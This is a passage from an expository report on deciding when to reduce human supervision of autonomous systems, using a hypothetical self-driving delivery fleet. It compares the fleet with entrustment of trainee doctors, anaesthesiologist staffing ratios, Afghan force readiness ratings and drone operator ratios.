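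Software updates raise a similar difficulty. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the accident statistics. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new evidence an update requires. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The requirement for the new version depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

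| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed for the old version because the calculation no longer assumes 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets its design target. A company that can justify the same confidence for the new version may do better to assess it from scratch. For the vans, the corresponding figures are 7,500 hours for the old version and about 2,100 or 19,000 for the new one.

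An update can make the vans worse even after a long record of improvement. The company could release updates less often or install each one on a few vans first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a phased release can leave several versions running at once, so the company must also check that they work safely together. Supervisors would need to know which version each van had.

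### A stage gate in full

A stage gate turns this evidence into a decision. Hospitals entrusting tasks to trainee doctors, regulators issuing vehicle permits and armed forces reviewing weapons all need something similar. The delivery company, with 60 vans that each have a supervisor, might set the following gate for moving to one supervisor per ten vans:

| Part of the gate | Terms |
|---|---|
| Entry evidence | 20,000 hours at one to one with no known silent failure, all on the current software; supervisors with ten vans catch at least 40% of planted faults |
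| Decision-maker | A safety manager whose budget does not benefit from the staff savings |
| Permitted tasks and places | Two supervisors monitor ten vans each in the business district, in daylight and dry weather; no van crosses a solid line without approval |
| Observation period | 33,000 hours with no failure that a supervisor misses; no software changes |
| Triggers for return | Set numbers of failures, a drop in the supervisors' catch rate, overload, or a change in software or conditions |

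By the earlier calculations, the company needs about 18,000 clean hours to rule out a rate above one silent failure per 6,000 hours. Because its supervisors miss one failure in ten, the requirement rises to 20,000 hours. If the company were already 90 per cent confident that the system met a target a hundred times stricter, about 5,000 hours would be enough.

During the observation period, each of the twenty vans also has an observer, who steps in only when the supervisor has missed something. The observers let the company count missed failures and prevent most of them from causing harm. The company needs 33,000 van-hours of observation because the observers themselves miss about a tenth of the failures. Twenty vans running ten hours a day take 165 days to reach that total. During that time the company pays 22 people to look after vans that used to need 20, so it saves money only after the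 period ends.

The observation period should be measured in hours of relevant experience, because six months would provide little evidence if most of the vans stayed in the depot. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on AI-run laboratories, likewise recommends basing changes in autonomy on demonstrated competence rather than an arbitrary timetable.

Besides saying yes or no, the manager can restrict where the system operates, or order further testing or a redesign. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test self-driving systems, lists these options. It also found that companies rely partly on engineering judgement and have no universal threshold for moving on.

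Choosing the numbers takes judgement, but the company should write them down before the trial starts. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that blames a fatal accident on bad luck and asks for more testing to prove it. If a company can extend its trial after every failure, it will eventually get a clean run by chance. The gate could allow one extension, to about 53,000 hours in total, and end the trial after a second missed failure.

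### Triggers for narrowing the ratio

After the trial, the company still needs to check that the conditions for the wider ratio hold. Safety engineers use safety performance indicators for this, measurements that, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), help them monitor whether the claims in a safety argument remain valid. Each indicator needs a threshold and a response:

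- After an injury, all vans stop until an investigator has found the cause.
- If there are three silent failures in 6,000 hours, the vans return to one supervisor each.
- If supervisors catch fewer than 40 per cent of planted faults in a month, each gets fewer vans.
- If supervisors are busy for more than 70 per cent of an hour, some vans pull over until the queue clears.
- When a van gets new software, it returns to one-to-one supervision until it has passed the gate again.
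- When heavy rain starts, vans without enough evidence for rain return to the depot.

Requests and silent failures need different responses. A surge of requests is visible immediately and may last an hour, so the company can restore the wider ratio when it ends. A rise in silent failures may mean the evidence for the wider ratio was wrong, so the company should repeat the gate.

A threshold for silent failures has to allow for chance. Twenty vans running ten hours a day accumulate 6,000 hours in a month. If they average one silent failure per 6,000 hours, the minimum standard for the wider ratio, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in any month. A company that narrowed the ratio after every failure would narrow it in most months, even though the vans met the standard.

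With a threshold of three failures, the chance of a false alarm is 8 per cent. If the vans deteriorated to one failure in 1,000 hours, the company would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting the change within a month. Both figures assume that someone notices every failure. Once the observers have gone and supervisors catch only 40 per cent of failures, the chance of detecting the change within a month falls to 43 per cent. A wider ratio therefore makes it harder to discover that the ratio is too wide, so the company must keep reviewing recordings after the trial ends.

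### Slow widening and fast narrowing

The gate widens autonomy slowly and narrows it quickly, partly because a failure carries much more information than an hour without one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the distance needed to support a claim about fatality rates to 3.9 billion miles. Their formula gives about 190 million miles without the death. The size of the difference comes partly from their cautious assumptions, but a mishap early in a trial is strong evidence against any claim that mishaps are very rare.

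Widening the ratio too early is also worse than widening it too late. A six-month delay costs the company extra wages, but widening the ratio six months too early may lead to people being hurt, and the supervisors may not notice why. When the company narrows the ratio, acting too late is the worse mistake.

Delay can still do harm, because vans that need one supervisor each may be too expensive to run, and the company may keep using human drivers who have more accidents. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes in the United States, though self-driving vehicles will also make errors. This objection to delay is strong once there is good evidence that supervised vans are safer than human drivers. Until then, it rests on an assumption that the trial is meant to test.

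Narrowing the vans' independence quickly also has risks. A supervisor who takes over an unfamiliar van may need more than half a minute to understand its situation, so a sudden change for all 60 vans could cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. The vans should stop somewhere safe before a supervisor takes control. Supervisors with very few vans may also intervene needlessly, as they did in the Coventry experiment.

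The most serious risk may be that supervisors stop reporting failures. If every report means extra shifts or lost bonuses, they have a reason to keep quiet, and the company loses the information its triggers depend on. The company could reduce this risk by protecting people who report failures and by taking its failure counts from reviewers who have no stake in the supervision ratio.

On balance, evidence of more silent failures justifies narrowing the vans' autonomy quickly, provided that the threshold allows for chance and the vans can stop safely. It makes sense to widen autonomy slowly while the evidence is thin. When only the number of requests has changed, there is little reason to narrow or widen it slowly.

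### When the company can no longer narrow the ratio

The company needs 60 supervisors on shift at a ratio of one to one, but only six at one to ten. If it dismisses the other 54 and a trigger then requires a return to one to one, it can supervise only six vans. The other 54 vans would have to stop while the company recruits and trains replacements, which could take months.

Stopping the vans may be acceptable if customers can wait for their parcels. It is much harder if a hospital depends on the vans for blood samples, or if the company has sold the ordinary vans that could have replaced them. Managers would then be under pressure to find reasons to ignore the trigger. The company should decide in advance whether it will reduce the number of vans per supervisor by adding people or by removing vans, and check that it can do so.

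The triggers are also likely to affect many vans at once. All 60 run the same software, so a fault found in one may be present in all. A reserve large enough to replace a few sick supervisors would be far too small.

If the company kept nine former supervisors in reserve, they and the six on shift could supervise all 60 vans at one to four, or 15 vans at one to one with the other 45 parked. The company would still save 45 of the original 60 posts. The nine could spend most of their time reviewing recordings and planting simulated faults, which the company needs done anyway.

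Even a full reserve can be inadequate if supervisors lose skill through lack of practice. Suppose each van needs someone to drive it remotely once every 50 hours. A supervisor with one van then drives every 50 hours, and a supervisor with ten drives every five. If the vans improve so that each needs this a tenth as often, the supervisor with ten is back to driving once every 50 hours. The remaining supervisors lose practice when the vans improve faster than the ratio widens, or when their work changes from driving to approving suggested routes, but not from a wider ratio alone.

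People in reserve get no practice unless the company arranges it. New recruits may never have driven a van remotely, and after a few years nobody in the control room may remember how to watch one continuously. The company could give each person in reserve a regular shift with a single van and simulator practice with faults that rarely occur on the road.

The company could also hold unannounced drills in which the whole fleet returns to one supervisor for every four vans. A drill would show how many supervisors arrive, how long they take and how many planted faults they catch. If only ten of the fifteen supervisors are ready within an hour, the company can count on supervising 40 vans at that ratio, and the other 20 should operate only where they can stop and wait safely.

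## How hospitals and armies have released people from supervision

Hospitals release trainee doctors from supervision every year, and the US-led coalitions in Iraq and Afghanistan tried to do the same with battalions and police districts. In both cases, someone has to judge from a limited number of observations how people will perform without supervision. The delivery company has the same problem at its stage gate.

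### Entrusting one task at a time

A trainee doctor may be ready to take a patient's history alone long before being ready to lead a resuscitation. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors grant independence for one "entrustable professional activity" at a time, meaning a piece of clinical work they can hand over once the trainee has shown the competence to do it. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* explains that competencies describe the learner and activities describe the work. Teachers match the two in a grid that shows which competencies a trainee needs before taking on each activity.

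Ten Cate's scale has five levels of supervision. The last column of this table gives the closest arrangement for a delivery van.

| Level | What the trainee does | Closest arrangement for a van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes | A person drives while the software only plans |
| 2 | Works under direct supervision | One person watches continuously and can take over |
| 3 | Works with a supervisor available on request | One person answers requests from several vans |
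| 4 | Works unsupervised | No remote supervisor |
| 5 | Supervises others | None in this fleet |

Some hospitals divide the levels further. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities*, about radiation technologists in Taiwan, splits level 3 into three steps. The supervisor first checks all of the trainee's work, then only the key items, and finally the key items only when needed. These checks can catch mistakes that the trainee never asked about. When the delivery company stops watching its vans, it could similarly review every recorded trip at first, then every difficult junction, then a sample.

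A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another, and the amount of supervision can also depend on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might stay out of the room and judge the student's summary afterwards, but might decide differently for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain.

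The written description of an activity sets limits on the trainee's independence. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes one for occupational therapists in eight parts, including the limits of the task, the risks if the trainee fails, the sources of evidence for deciding how much independence to allow, and an expiry date. The expiry date is useful because people lose skills they don't practise. A self-driving van's permit could also expire, for instance if the van had not driven in snow since the previous winter.

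The level numbers mean little without their definitions. According to *The development of a framework of entrustable professional activities*, medical educators in Ireland agreed that first-year doctors should reach level 4 in seven activities. They defined level 4 as having a supervisor "on-site and available, just in case", which sounds closer to ten Cate's level 3. *Bridging the gap* concerns an emergency department where first-year doctors must be supervised at all times, so reaching level 4 that year may not be practical. It proposes three steps between levels 2 and 3 instead.

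### How far to trust an assessor's judgement

Supervisors also decide informally, many times a day, how closely to watch a trainee. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory* notes that they often do so without saying why, and that the needs of the service often guide them. On a busy night, a trainee may work alone because nobody is free to watch, and a supervisor may later mistake this for a sign that the trainee was ready.

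Some assessment forms try to prevent supervisors from rating students without enough basis. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors first had to state whether they had directly observed the student with patients and whether they felt comfortable judging. They then judged how much supervision the student would need with the next patient, or chose "unable to evaluate", which the researchers recorded as a missing value. Supervisors who may be affected by their answer have a reason to consider it carefully.

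Even a careful supervisor sees only a few cases, some of them easy, and may be stricter or more lenient than colleagues. Researchers measure the resulting uncertainty as reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between trainees. If one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.2, so that four-fifths of the variation between single ratings is noise. Averaging four ratings raises the reliability to 0.5, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.8. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Sixteen ratings from one supervisor who likes the trainee would share a bias, so a hospital needs several assessors as well as several cases. Even then, the assessors may all be too lenient. High reliability would show that they rank trainees consistently, but not that the best trainee is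 safe to work unsupervised.

### One anaesthesiologist and four operations

Once the people under supervision are competent, a hospital can assign more of them to each supervisor. In the United States, one anaesthesiologist often directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* explains that another clinician, such as a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee doctor, stays with each patient throughout.

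Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist for the "medical direction" of at most four operations at a time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 415* also lists seven duties that the doctor must carry out for each patient:

- examine the patient beforehand;
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
- take part in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking the patient where these apply;
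- make sure that a qualified person does everything else in the plan;
- check on the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
- stay physically present and available for emergencies;
- provide any care needed afterwards.

The doctor must not do other work that would interfere with these duties. This rule is more useful than a ratio alone because it also specifies what the supervisor does. However, it is a condition of payment, so doctors can still take on a fifth operation. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a Medicare contractor, classifies work on more than four operations separately, as "medical supervision". The limit is two operations when the doctor is teaching trainee doctors.

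The demanding stages of different operations can coincide. Suppose each operation lasts three hours and needs the anaesthesiologist for the first ten minutes and the last ten. If two operations start at unrelated times, both need the doctor at once for 1.2 per cent of the time. With four, at least two need the doctor at once for 6.4 per cent of the time, although these stages add up to less than half of the doctor's day. If all four start at eight in the morning, they are certain to need the doctor at the same time.

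Under this rule, every patient already has a trained clinician at the bedside, watching continuously and able to act within seconds. The equivalent would be four vans that each have a safety driver, with one senior colleague supervising the four drivers. The rule is therefore not evidence that one person can safely supervise four vans alone.

### Complications when operations overlap

The largest test of this ratio, *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022), examined records of major operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each doctor was covering during each patient's surgery. If the doctor covered two operations for the first hour and four for the second, the average was three.

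The researchers selected 578,815 of 866,453 patients to form four groups that were similar in recorded health, type of operation and hospital. The main outcome was whether a patient died within 30 days or had at least one of six kinds of major complication, such as heart trouble, bleeding or infection.

| Operations the doctor covered, on average | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
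| One | 48,555 | Not the comparison group |
| More than one, up to two | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Compared with patients whose doctor covered one to two operations, the odds of a bad outcome were 4 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 8 per cent) when the doctor covered two to three, and 15 per cent higher (9 to 21 per cent) when the doctor covered three to four. The widest ratio was associated with about seven more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. That difference is small for one patient and would be too small for any single doctor to notice, but it is large for a health system.

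The University of Michigan wrote that covering more operations "led to" more complications, which is a stronger claim than the study can support. The researchers did not assign patients to ratios at random, and matching can balance only what the records contain. A hospital may have each anaesthesiologist cover more operations on days when it is also short of nurses and surgeons, and those shortages could harm patients even if the anaesthesia ratio made no difference. The steady rise from group to group fits a causal effect, but it would also appear if the other shortages grew worse as anaesthesiologists covered more operations.

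Bias could also have made the study understate the harm, if doctors gave the widest ratios to patients who were healthier in ways the records missed. Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthesiologist at Michigan, said that doctors had long thought covering four rooms should be "reserved for situations where we think it's safe". He called for others to replicate the result. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*, the study left out operations where the anaesthesiologist worked alone or trainee doctors were heavily involved, so it can't show how a wide ratio works with less experienced staff.

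Studies of intensive care are less consistent. *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria*, a review, cites French research in which deaths during a shift doubled when each doctor had more than 14 patients instead of fewer than eight. A British study also linked the ratio to deaths, but later research in Australia and New Zealand and a 2023 study of 29 units in the United States found no link. Several of these studies averaged the ratio over time, which can hide a few dangerous hours. The hospital evidence makes it plausible that wide ratios cause some harm, but it doesn't establish the ratio at which harm begins.

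### Rating army and police units

Starting in 2005, the coalition in Iraq rated Iraqi battalions on a four-level scale. A battalion at the top level could plan, carry out and sustain operations by itself, while one at the second level needed coalition support. In September 2005 General George Casey, the coalition's commander, told Congress that the number of battalions at the top level had fallen from three to one.

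In Afghanistan, US forces introduced a similar scale in the same year, with level 1 for the most capable units. Most of the public evidence about it comes from the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (SIGAR, 2010) was the first independent review of the ratings. SIGAR's auditors visited 18 army and police units and compared the ratings with what they saw.

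The foreign soldiers who worked with each unit rated its staffing, equipment, training and other capabilities every month. Some were mentors, who gave advice, and others were partners, who also planned and fought alongside the unit. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units had the top rating.

When an army unit earned the top rating, the coalition cut back its support so that mentors could go to weaker units. It planned to remove all mentors from a police unit once that unit had held the top rating through a period of monitoring.

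This gave Afghan units a reason to avoid the top rating. Advisers brought protection, supplies, money and prestige, and army units feared that reaching level 1 would mean "you're on your own". It was also reasonable for units that depended on the coalition for logistics to want to keep their advisers.

### Why the ratings overstated what units could do

Despite that incentive, SIGAR found that the ratings were often too high, largely because they relied on counts. Staffing, training and equipment figures made up 70 per cent of the measures on the police checklist. The rest came from 156 questions that assessors answered "yes", "no" or "not observed", and the form produced a rating even if many answers were missing. One police mentor complained that the form gave a high rating whenever the numbers were good, even when the mentor was trying to report something worse.

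Even accurate counts could mislead. One army battalion received the top rating for personnel because it had 795 soldiers assigned to 796 positions, but only 469 were present for duty. The police in Bati Kot, a top-rated district, had ten vehicles but only three capable drivers. A delivery company would make the same mistake if it counted the supervisors on its payroll instead of those in the control room.

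Over the year to January 2010, 20 of 51 army units and 22 of 31 police districts with the top rating, level 1, dropped at least one level. Some of these drops may have been noise, since unreliable ratings put some units at the top by luck, and those units tend to slip at the next assessment. Eleven of the 20 army units were back at level 1 by the end of the period, which fits this explanation. Only four of the 22 police districts had returned to level 1, so most of the police decline was probably real. SIGAR attributed the police decline to officers leaving, transfers to other posts and a lack of continued mentoring.

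Separate teams checked each army unit before it could receive the top rating, a safeguard the police lacked. By February 2010, however, the coalition had moved four of the seven teams to other work. The teams warned against shrinking a unit's mentor group immediately after it received the top rating, because top-rated units generally still had weaknesses.

In April 2010 the coalition introduced the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. Advisers now had to rate 14 areas as well as the unit as a whole, and justify each rating in writing. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) found that some teams wrote only "yes" or "no", while others wrote at length without answering the question. New adviser teams tended to rate units lower than their predecessors had. Officials said this was because the new teams could not see what earlier teams had observed. The Afghan unit itself had not changed,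 so its rating depended partly on who assessed it.

Commanders responded by reviewing ratings before approving them. Headquarters examined every rating that changed but lacked the staff to examine unchanged ones, so a new team had to defend its rating only if it differed from its predecessor's. The check probably removed some careless changes but also made it easier for an outdated rating to survive.

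Officials renamed the levels repeatedly, partly because the ratings had become inflated. SIGAR found that the overall standards stayed much the same, though some thresholds moved. An army unit at first needed more than 85 per cent of its critical equipment to reach one level, but later needed only 75 per cent. The coalition raised another threshold, from a third of police officers having basic training to half.

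### Fewer advisers and less information

Advisers were also the coalition's main source of information, so it knew less about units as it withdrew their advisers. In December 2009, 44 per cent of the expected police reports were missing. Headquarters carried old ratings forward, in some cases for four months. One mentor team in Kabul took on an extra assignment and began telephoning some of its police districts instead of visiting them, but continued to submit ratings.

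The police in Baghlan-e Jadid, a district in northern Afghanistan, reached the top rating, level 1, in August 2008, and the coalition removed all their mentors in June 2009. By March 2010, nobody had directly assessed the police since the mentors left, but headquarters still listed them at level 1. When SIGAR asked to visit, US mentors replied that the district was not secure. One official said that the force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions". The main fault in the record was that the coalition had no basis for the rating, which would have been true even if the police had done well. This was the only police district from which the coalition had fully withdrawn under the programme, so it can't show how often such failures happened.

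At other times, officials recorded missing information as poor performance. The Pentagon gave Congress ratings for up to 559 police units, and it gave the lowest rating to those that nobody had assessed. In March 2010, advisers were directly assessing only 229 units. A unit without an assessment could therefore appear at either end of the scale.

The later system had a separate category for units that advisers had not assessed, which makes it possible to see what happened during the withdrawal:

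| | Early 2012 | Mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Army units assessed | 200 of 204 | 195 of 316 |
| Army units with the top rating | 20 | 93 |
| Top-rated share of assessed army units | 10% | 48% |
| Police units assessed | 342 of 366 | 116 of 517 |
| Police units with the top rating | 65 | 64 |
| Top-rated share of assessed police units | 19% | 55% |

By then the top rating was "independent with advisors", so even these units still had some support. SIGAR attributed the growing number of unassessed units to the withdrawal. That explanation fits the police well, since their assessments fell by two-thirds. But the number of army assessments hardly changed, and most of the growth in unassessed army units came from a longer list of units.

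A fall in the number of observations can look like progress, as it does in the police figures. The share of units with the top rating almost tripled, but the number of those units fell by one. Advisers may have stayed with the better units, or the weaker ones may have been harder to reach. A delivery company could give the same false impression by reviewing only recordings from its best streets. It should report every success rate together with the number of vans or trips that went unchecked.

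Coalition officials told SIGAR that they were losing confidence in the overall assessment and would have to rely more on the Afghan forces' self-reports. They planned to compare those reports with the coalition's ratings three times before October 2014. This was a sensible way to test self-reporting while some independent observers remained, but SIGAR found no full plan for what would follow. NATO later classified the unit ratings. The World (2016) reported that, before then, the ratings had shown police units declining in training, leadership and other areas.

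### Other reasons for the collapses

The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021, as the last US troops were leaving. Inflated ratings may have contributed by leading the coalition to withdraw too soon, but other causes probably mattered more.

The United States had agreed with the Taliban in 2020 to withdraw, but politics had set the schedule long before then. Government Executive (2017) reports SIGAR's finding that the military planned around "politically constrained timelines" instead of realistic assessments of readiness. Because the decision to withdraw did not depend on readiness ratings, accurate ones would have made little difference. Some ratings were unfavorable anyway. The Intercept (2015) reported that the Afghan army had not reached the highest rating in any category, and that the government had no reliable system for counting and paying its forces.

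Afghan forces also depended on support that unit ratings did not measure. SIGAR (2023) describes the Afghan air force as their greatest advantage over the Taliban, and nobody expected it to sustain itself before 2030. In May 2021 the United States withdrew the contractors who maintained the air force's aircraft on site. The army could not move supplies fast enough by road, and units complained of shortages of ammunition and food.

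Foreign planning and training had also been poor. The NATO training mission had less than half the staff it needed, and one US officer watched television police dramas to learn what to teach. According to SIGAR's review of lessons from the war, the forces faced a larger threat after the withdrawal than their designers had anticipated. Corruption, political leaders who fled and soldiers who no longer expected to win also contributed.

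Several Iraqi army divisions collapsed in a similar way in June 2014, as the Islamic State group took Mosul. US troops had left two and a half years earlier. Iraqi leaders had since replaced capable commanders with loyal ones, and many soldiers existed only on the payroll. An assessment that advisers made in 2011 could have been accurate then but useless by 2014.

The ratings are therefore better evidence about measurement than about the causes of defeat. In a later report quoted by the broadcaster VOA, SIGAR said that the changes in the rating systems reflected lasting doubts about how to measure capability, and that overoptimism made some assessments less credible. SIGAR's *Afghanistan National Defense and Security Forces* (2018) found that the Pentagon still lacked the data to evaluate its own advisers in the Afghan ministries.

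### How far the comparison with machines holds

A trainee can tell a supervisor why she chose a drug and where she felt unsure. One conversation may reveal a misunderstanding that would otherwise take hundreds of patients to discover. Software can also give a reason for a decision, but that reason may not be what led to it. A few observed cases therefore justify more trust in a trainee than in software. However, engineers can rerun software with one detail changed, which is a better test than its explanation and is impossible with a doctor.

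A doctor who works unsupervised can lose a licence for carelessness and usually cares what happens to the patient, so has two reasons to ask for help in time. Nobody can discipline a van, so the company keeps all the responsibility after a handover. The safety manager who decides at the stage gate therefore needs the authority to refuse. Responsibility doesn't guarantee candour. Afghan units had reasons to look less capable than they were, while a van's maker is tempted to make it look more capable than it is.

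Four nurse anaesthetists have different training and habits, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same hour. Suppose each of four operations has a 1 per cent chance of an emergency in a given hour. If the emergencies are independent, two or more coincide in about one hour in 1,700. But if four copies of a program share a flaw, and the condition that triggers it arises in 1 per cent of hours, all four fail together in one hour in 100. A ratio that works for nurses may therefore give one supervisor far too many identical vans. Setting a ratio is harder still for software agents when copies can act together.

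Copies also have the advantage that experience with one is evidence about the others. Sixty vans can collect 30,000 hours of driving in 50 days, while a doctor who works 2,000 hours a year would take fifteen years and could not count a colleague's hours. Identical software also avoids some of the differences that SIGAR found between Afghan units with the same rating, although the vans' streets, sensors and maintenance may still differ.

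A doctor's skills change gradually, so last month's assessment is usually still a fair guide, but a software update can change every van overnight. The nearest human equivalent is a police district with high turnover, such as Waza Zadran in Afghanistan. There, 23 officers completed a training programme in April 2008, and the district later reached the top rating. By July 2009 only six of its 53 posts were filled, and by February 2010 it had fallen to the lowest rating. The rating was attached to the district, although it depended on the skills of officers who later left. The company's gate avoids this mistake by tying the vans' record to one software version.

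The company can put the same van through one dangerous junction 10,000 times in simulation, changing the light, traffic or rain each time, and repeat the whole set after every update. Hospitals also use simulators, but trainees get tired, learn the exercise and have patients to see. The ability to repeat tests this often is the strongest reason to expect that a handover to machines could rest on better evidence than a handover to people. Programs also need more testing, because a person who handles twenty varied cases well has usually understood something general, while a program may fail when an unimportant detail changes. More tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing, as happened when the coalition counted vehicles without drivers.

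Trainees who reach level 5 supervise the next generation, so a hospital that trains people well also produces its future supervisors. The company running the vans has to arrange that training itself, because a van's good driving doesn't prepare anyone to supervise vans.

Advisers assessed Afghan units while US soldiers were still solving the units' supply problems. One top-rated battalion depended mainly on those soldiers for supplies, so its performance with their help was weak evidence of what it could do alone. A van may likewise depend on a supervisor who quietly corrects its route, or on technicians who clean its sensors between trips. Before reducing either kind of help, the company could withhold it from a few vans on closed streets, with someone ready to stop them, and see how long they keep working.

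## Military uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and swarms

Armed forces have spent more than twenty years trying to have one person operate several uncrewed aircraft. They started with several people for each aircraft. The Predator, an armed American surveillance drone, needed a pilot and a sensor operator, who aimed the cameras. The smaller Shadow also needed two people, as Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of research on supervising several vehicles.

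The crew at the controls is a small part of the workforce. A slide from the Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, lists 210 people supporting four uncrewed aircraft. Of these, 54 work in mission control; 61 launch, recover and maintain the aircraft; and 95 process and analyse what the aircraft collect. Ten of the 54 people in mission control are pilots. If one pilot could always do the work of four, the total would fall by seven or eight people, or less than 4 per cent.

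Long flights add to the number of crew needed. Rob Perrin, an officer about to train as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie", because it can stay in the air after its crew's working day ends and a fresh crew takes over.

The Air Force still had good reason to want fewer pilots per aircraft. The same slide shows Predator and Reaper patrols rising from 5 in 2004 to 65 in 2014. Congressional auditors found that the service had too few drone pilots and sensor operators for most of 2016 to 2019, according to The Washington Times (2020). Some worked longer shifts and flew missions back to back without rest, and many left.

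### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force's main attempt to have one pilot fly several aircraft was a ground station called Multi-Aircraft Control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* describes tests at Edwards Air Force Base in which one pilot flew two Predators and later four. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and that the Air Force soon used it over Iraq. The pilot could engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator.

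The ratio of operators to aircraft was one to four for flying and one to one for the cameras, so four Predators needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* reports that the Air Force had one ground station that could control four Predators but seldom used it operationally. In 2009 General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said that the service still used one crew for each Predator and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009).

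Aviation Week gives no reason, but the design suggests one. The pilot can manage all four aircraft only while no more than one needs full attention. If each needs it for 10 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need it at once for about 5 per cent of the time. If a busier mission raises the 10 per cent to 30, that 5 per cent rises to about 35. The station suited quiet surveillance, but a commander could not be sure that a patrol would stay quiet.

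Other proposals also aimed to reduce the number of crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman suggested letting sensor operators watch a site by themselves on many missions, with a pilot taking over on request for an airstrike. In 2015 Lieutenant General Otto proposed having one person do both crew jobs on some missions, using a redesigned cockpit. The Predator and Reaper programmes needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators, according to The World (2015). Combining the two jobs can save more crew than having one pilot fly several aircraft. Otto's plan would need four people for four aircraft, one fewer than Multi-Aircraft Control, and nobody would have to fly more than one.

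### Why the ratio differs by function

Cummings and colleagues divide the control of an uncrewed aircraft into nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next follows a route, reaches places on time and avoids threats. The outermost manages the mission and the sensors or weapons. Checking the aircraft's health is a separate, intermittent task. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so a person who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. The researchers attribute numerous Predator crashes to operators who prioritized the loops in the wrong order.

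The number of vehicles that one person can manage rises as software takes over the inner loops. The studies they reviewed gave these figures:

| What the person did | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Controlled navigation and sensors, with reliable automation | 2 |
| Directed attacks on enemy air defences | 5 |
| Set goals for munitions that searched for targets and coordinated among themselves | 8 |
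| Managed the missions of cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves | 12 |

These figures come from different simulations with different standards of success, and the coordination assumed for the eight munitions did not yet exist. Cummings and colleagues doubt that the studies can be compared closely. The pattern is still plausible, because a person who only chooses goals has less to do for each vehicle.

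Armed forces may want a person to decide on each weapon release, no matter how well the aircraft fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, who was responsible for the Air Force's plans for remotely piloted aircraft, described a future in which one pilot oversees a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones while a human still decides on airstrikes.

An invented example shows how far the two ratios can diverge. Forty aircraft search an area, and one person sets their routes. Each aircraft finds a possible target once an hour, and someone needs three minutes to check the image, look for civilians and decide. This adds up to 120 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy two people completely, or three if each is to be busy less than 70 per cent of the time. The fleet would then have one person for routes and three for engagements. Doubling the number of aircraft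 would require three more people to judge targets, but might not require a second route planner.

Even when there are enough operators, they may not judge carefully. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others in which operators accepted or rejected attack plans proposed by simulated combat drones. The operators grew complacent and became used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that were not targets. In combat, each approval can kill someone, so a rule that a person must approve every strike also needs to limit how many approvals that person gives in an hour and test how many bad proposals they reject.

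Giving different functions different amounts of autonomy also has drawbacks. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise experiments for the Air Force in which people assigned tasks to simulated drones and then changed the drones' routes. People worked faster when both jobs were automated to a similar degree. When only one was highly automated, they made more mode errors, meaning they acted on a false belief about what the software was doing. In another of these experiments, people took longer to plan routes under high automation because they checked the software's imperfect suggestions.

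Small changes to a display can help an operator switch between aircraft. Ruff and Calhoun tested a transition in which the camera view appeared to rise out of one drone's picture, show the wider area and descend into the next drone's picture. This delayed the new picture by several seconds, but people then made better decisions about where to point the camera. The delay could be worthwhile for a pilot who has to take over a second Predator.

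### Aircraft that work together out of contact

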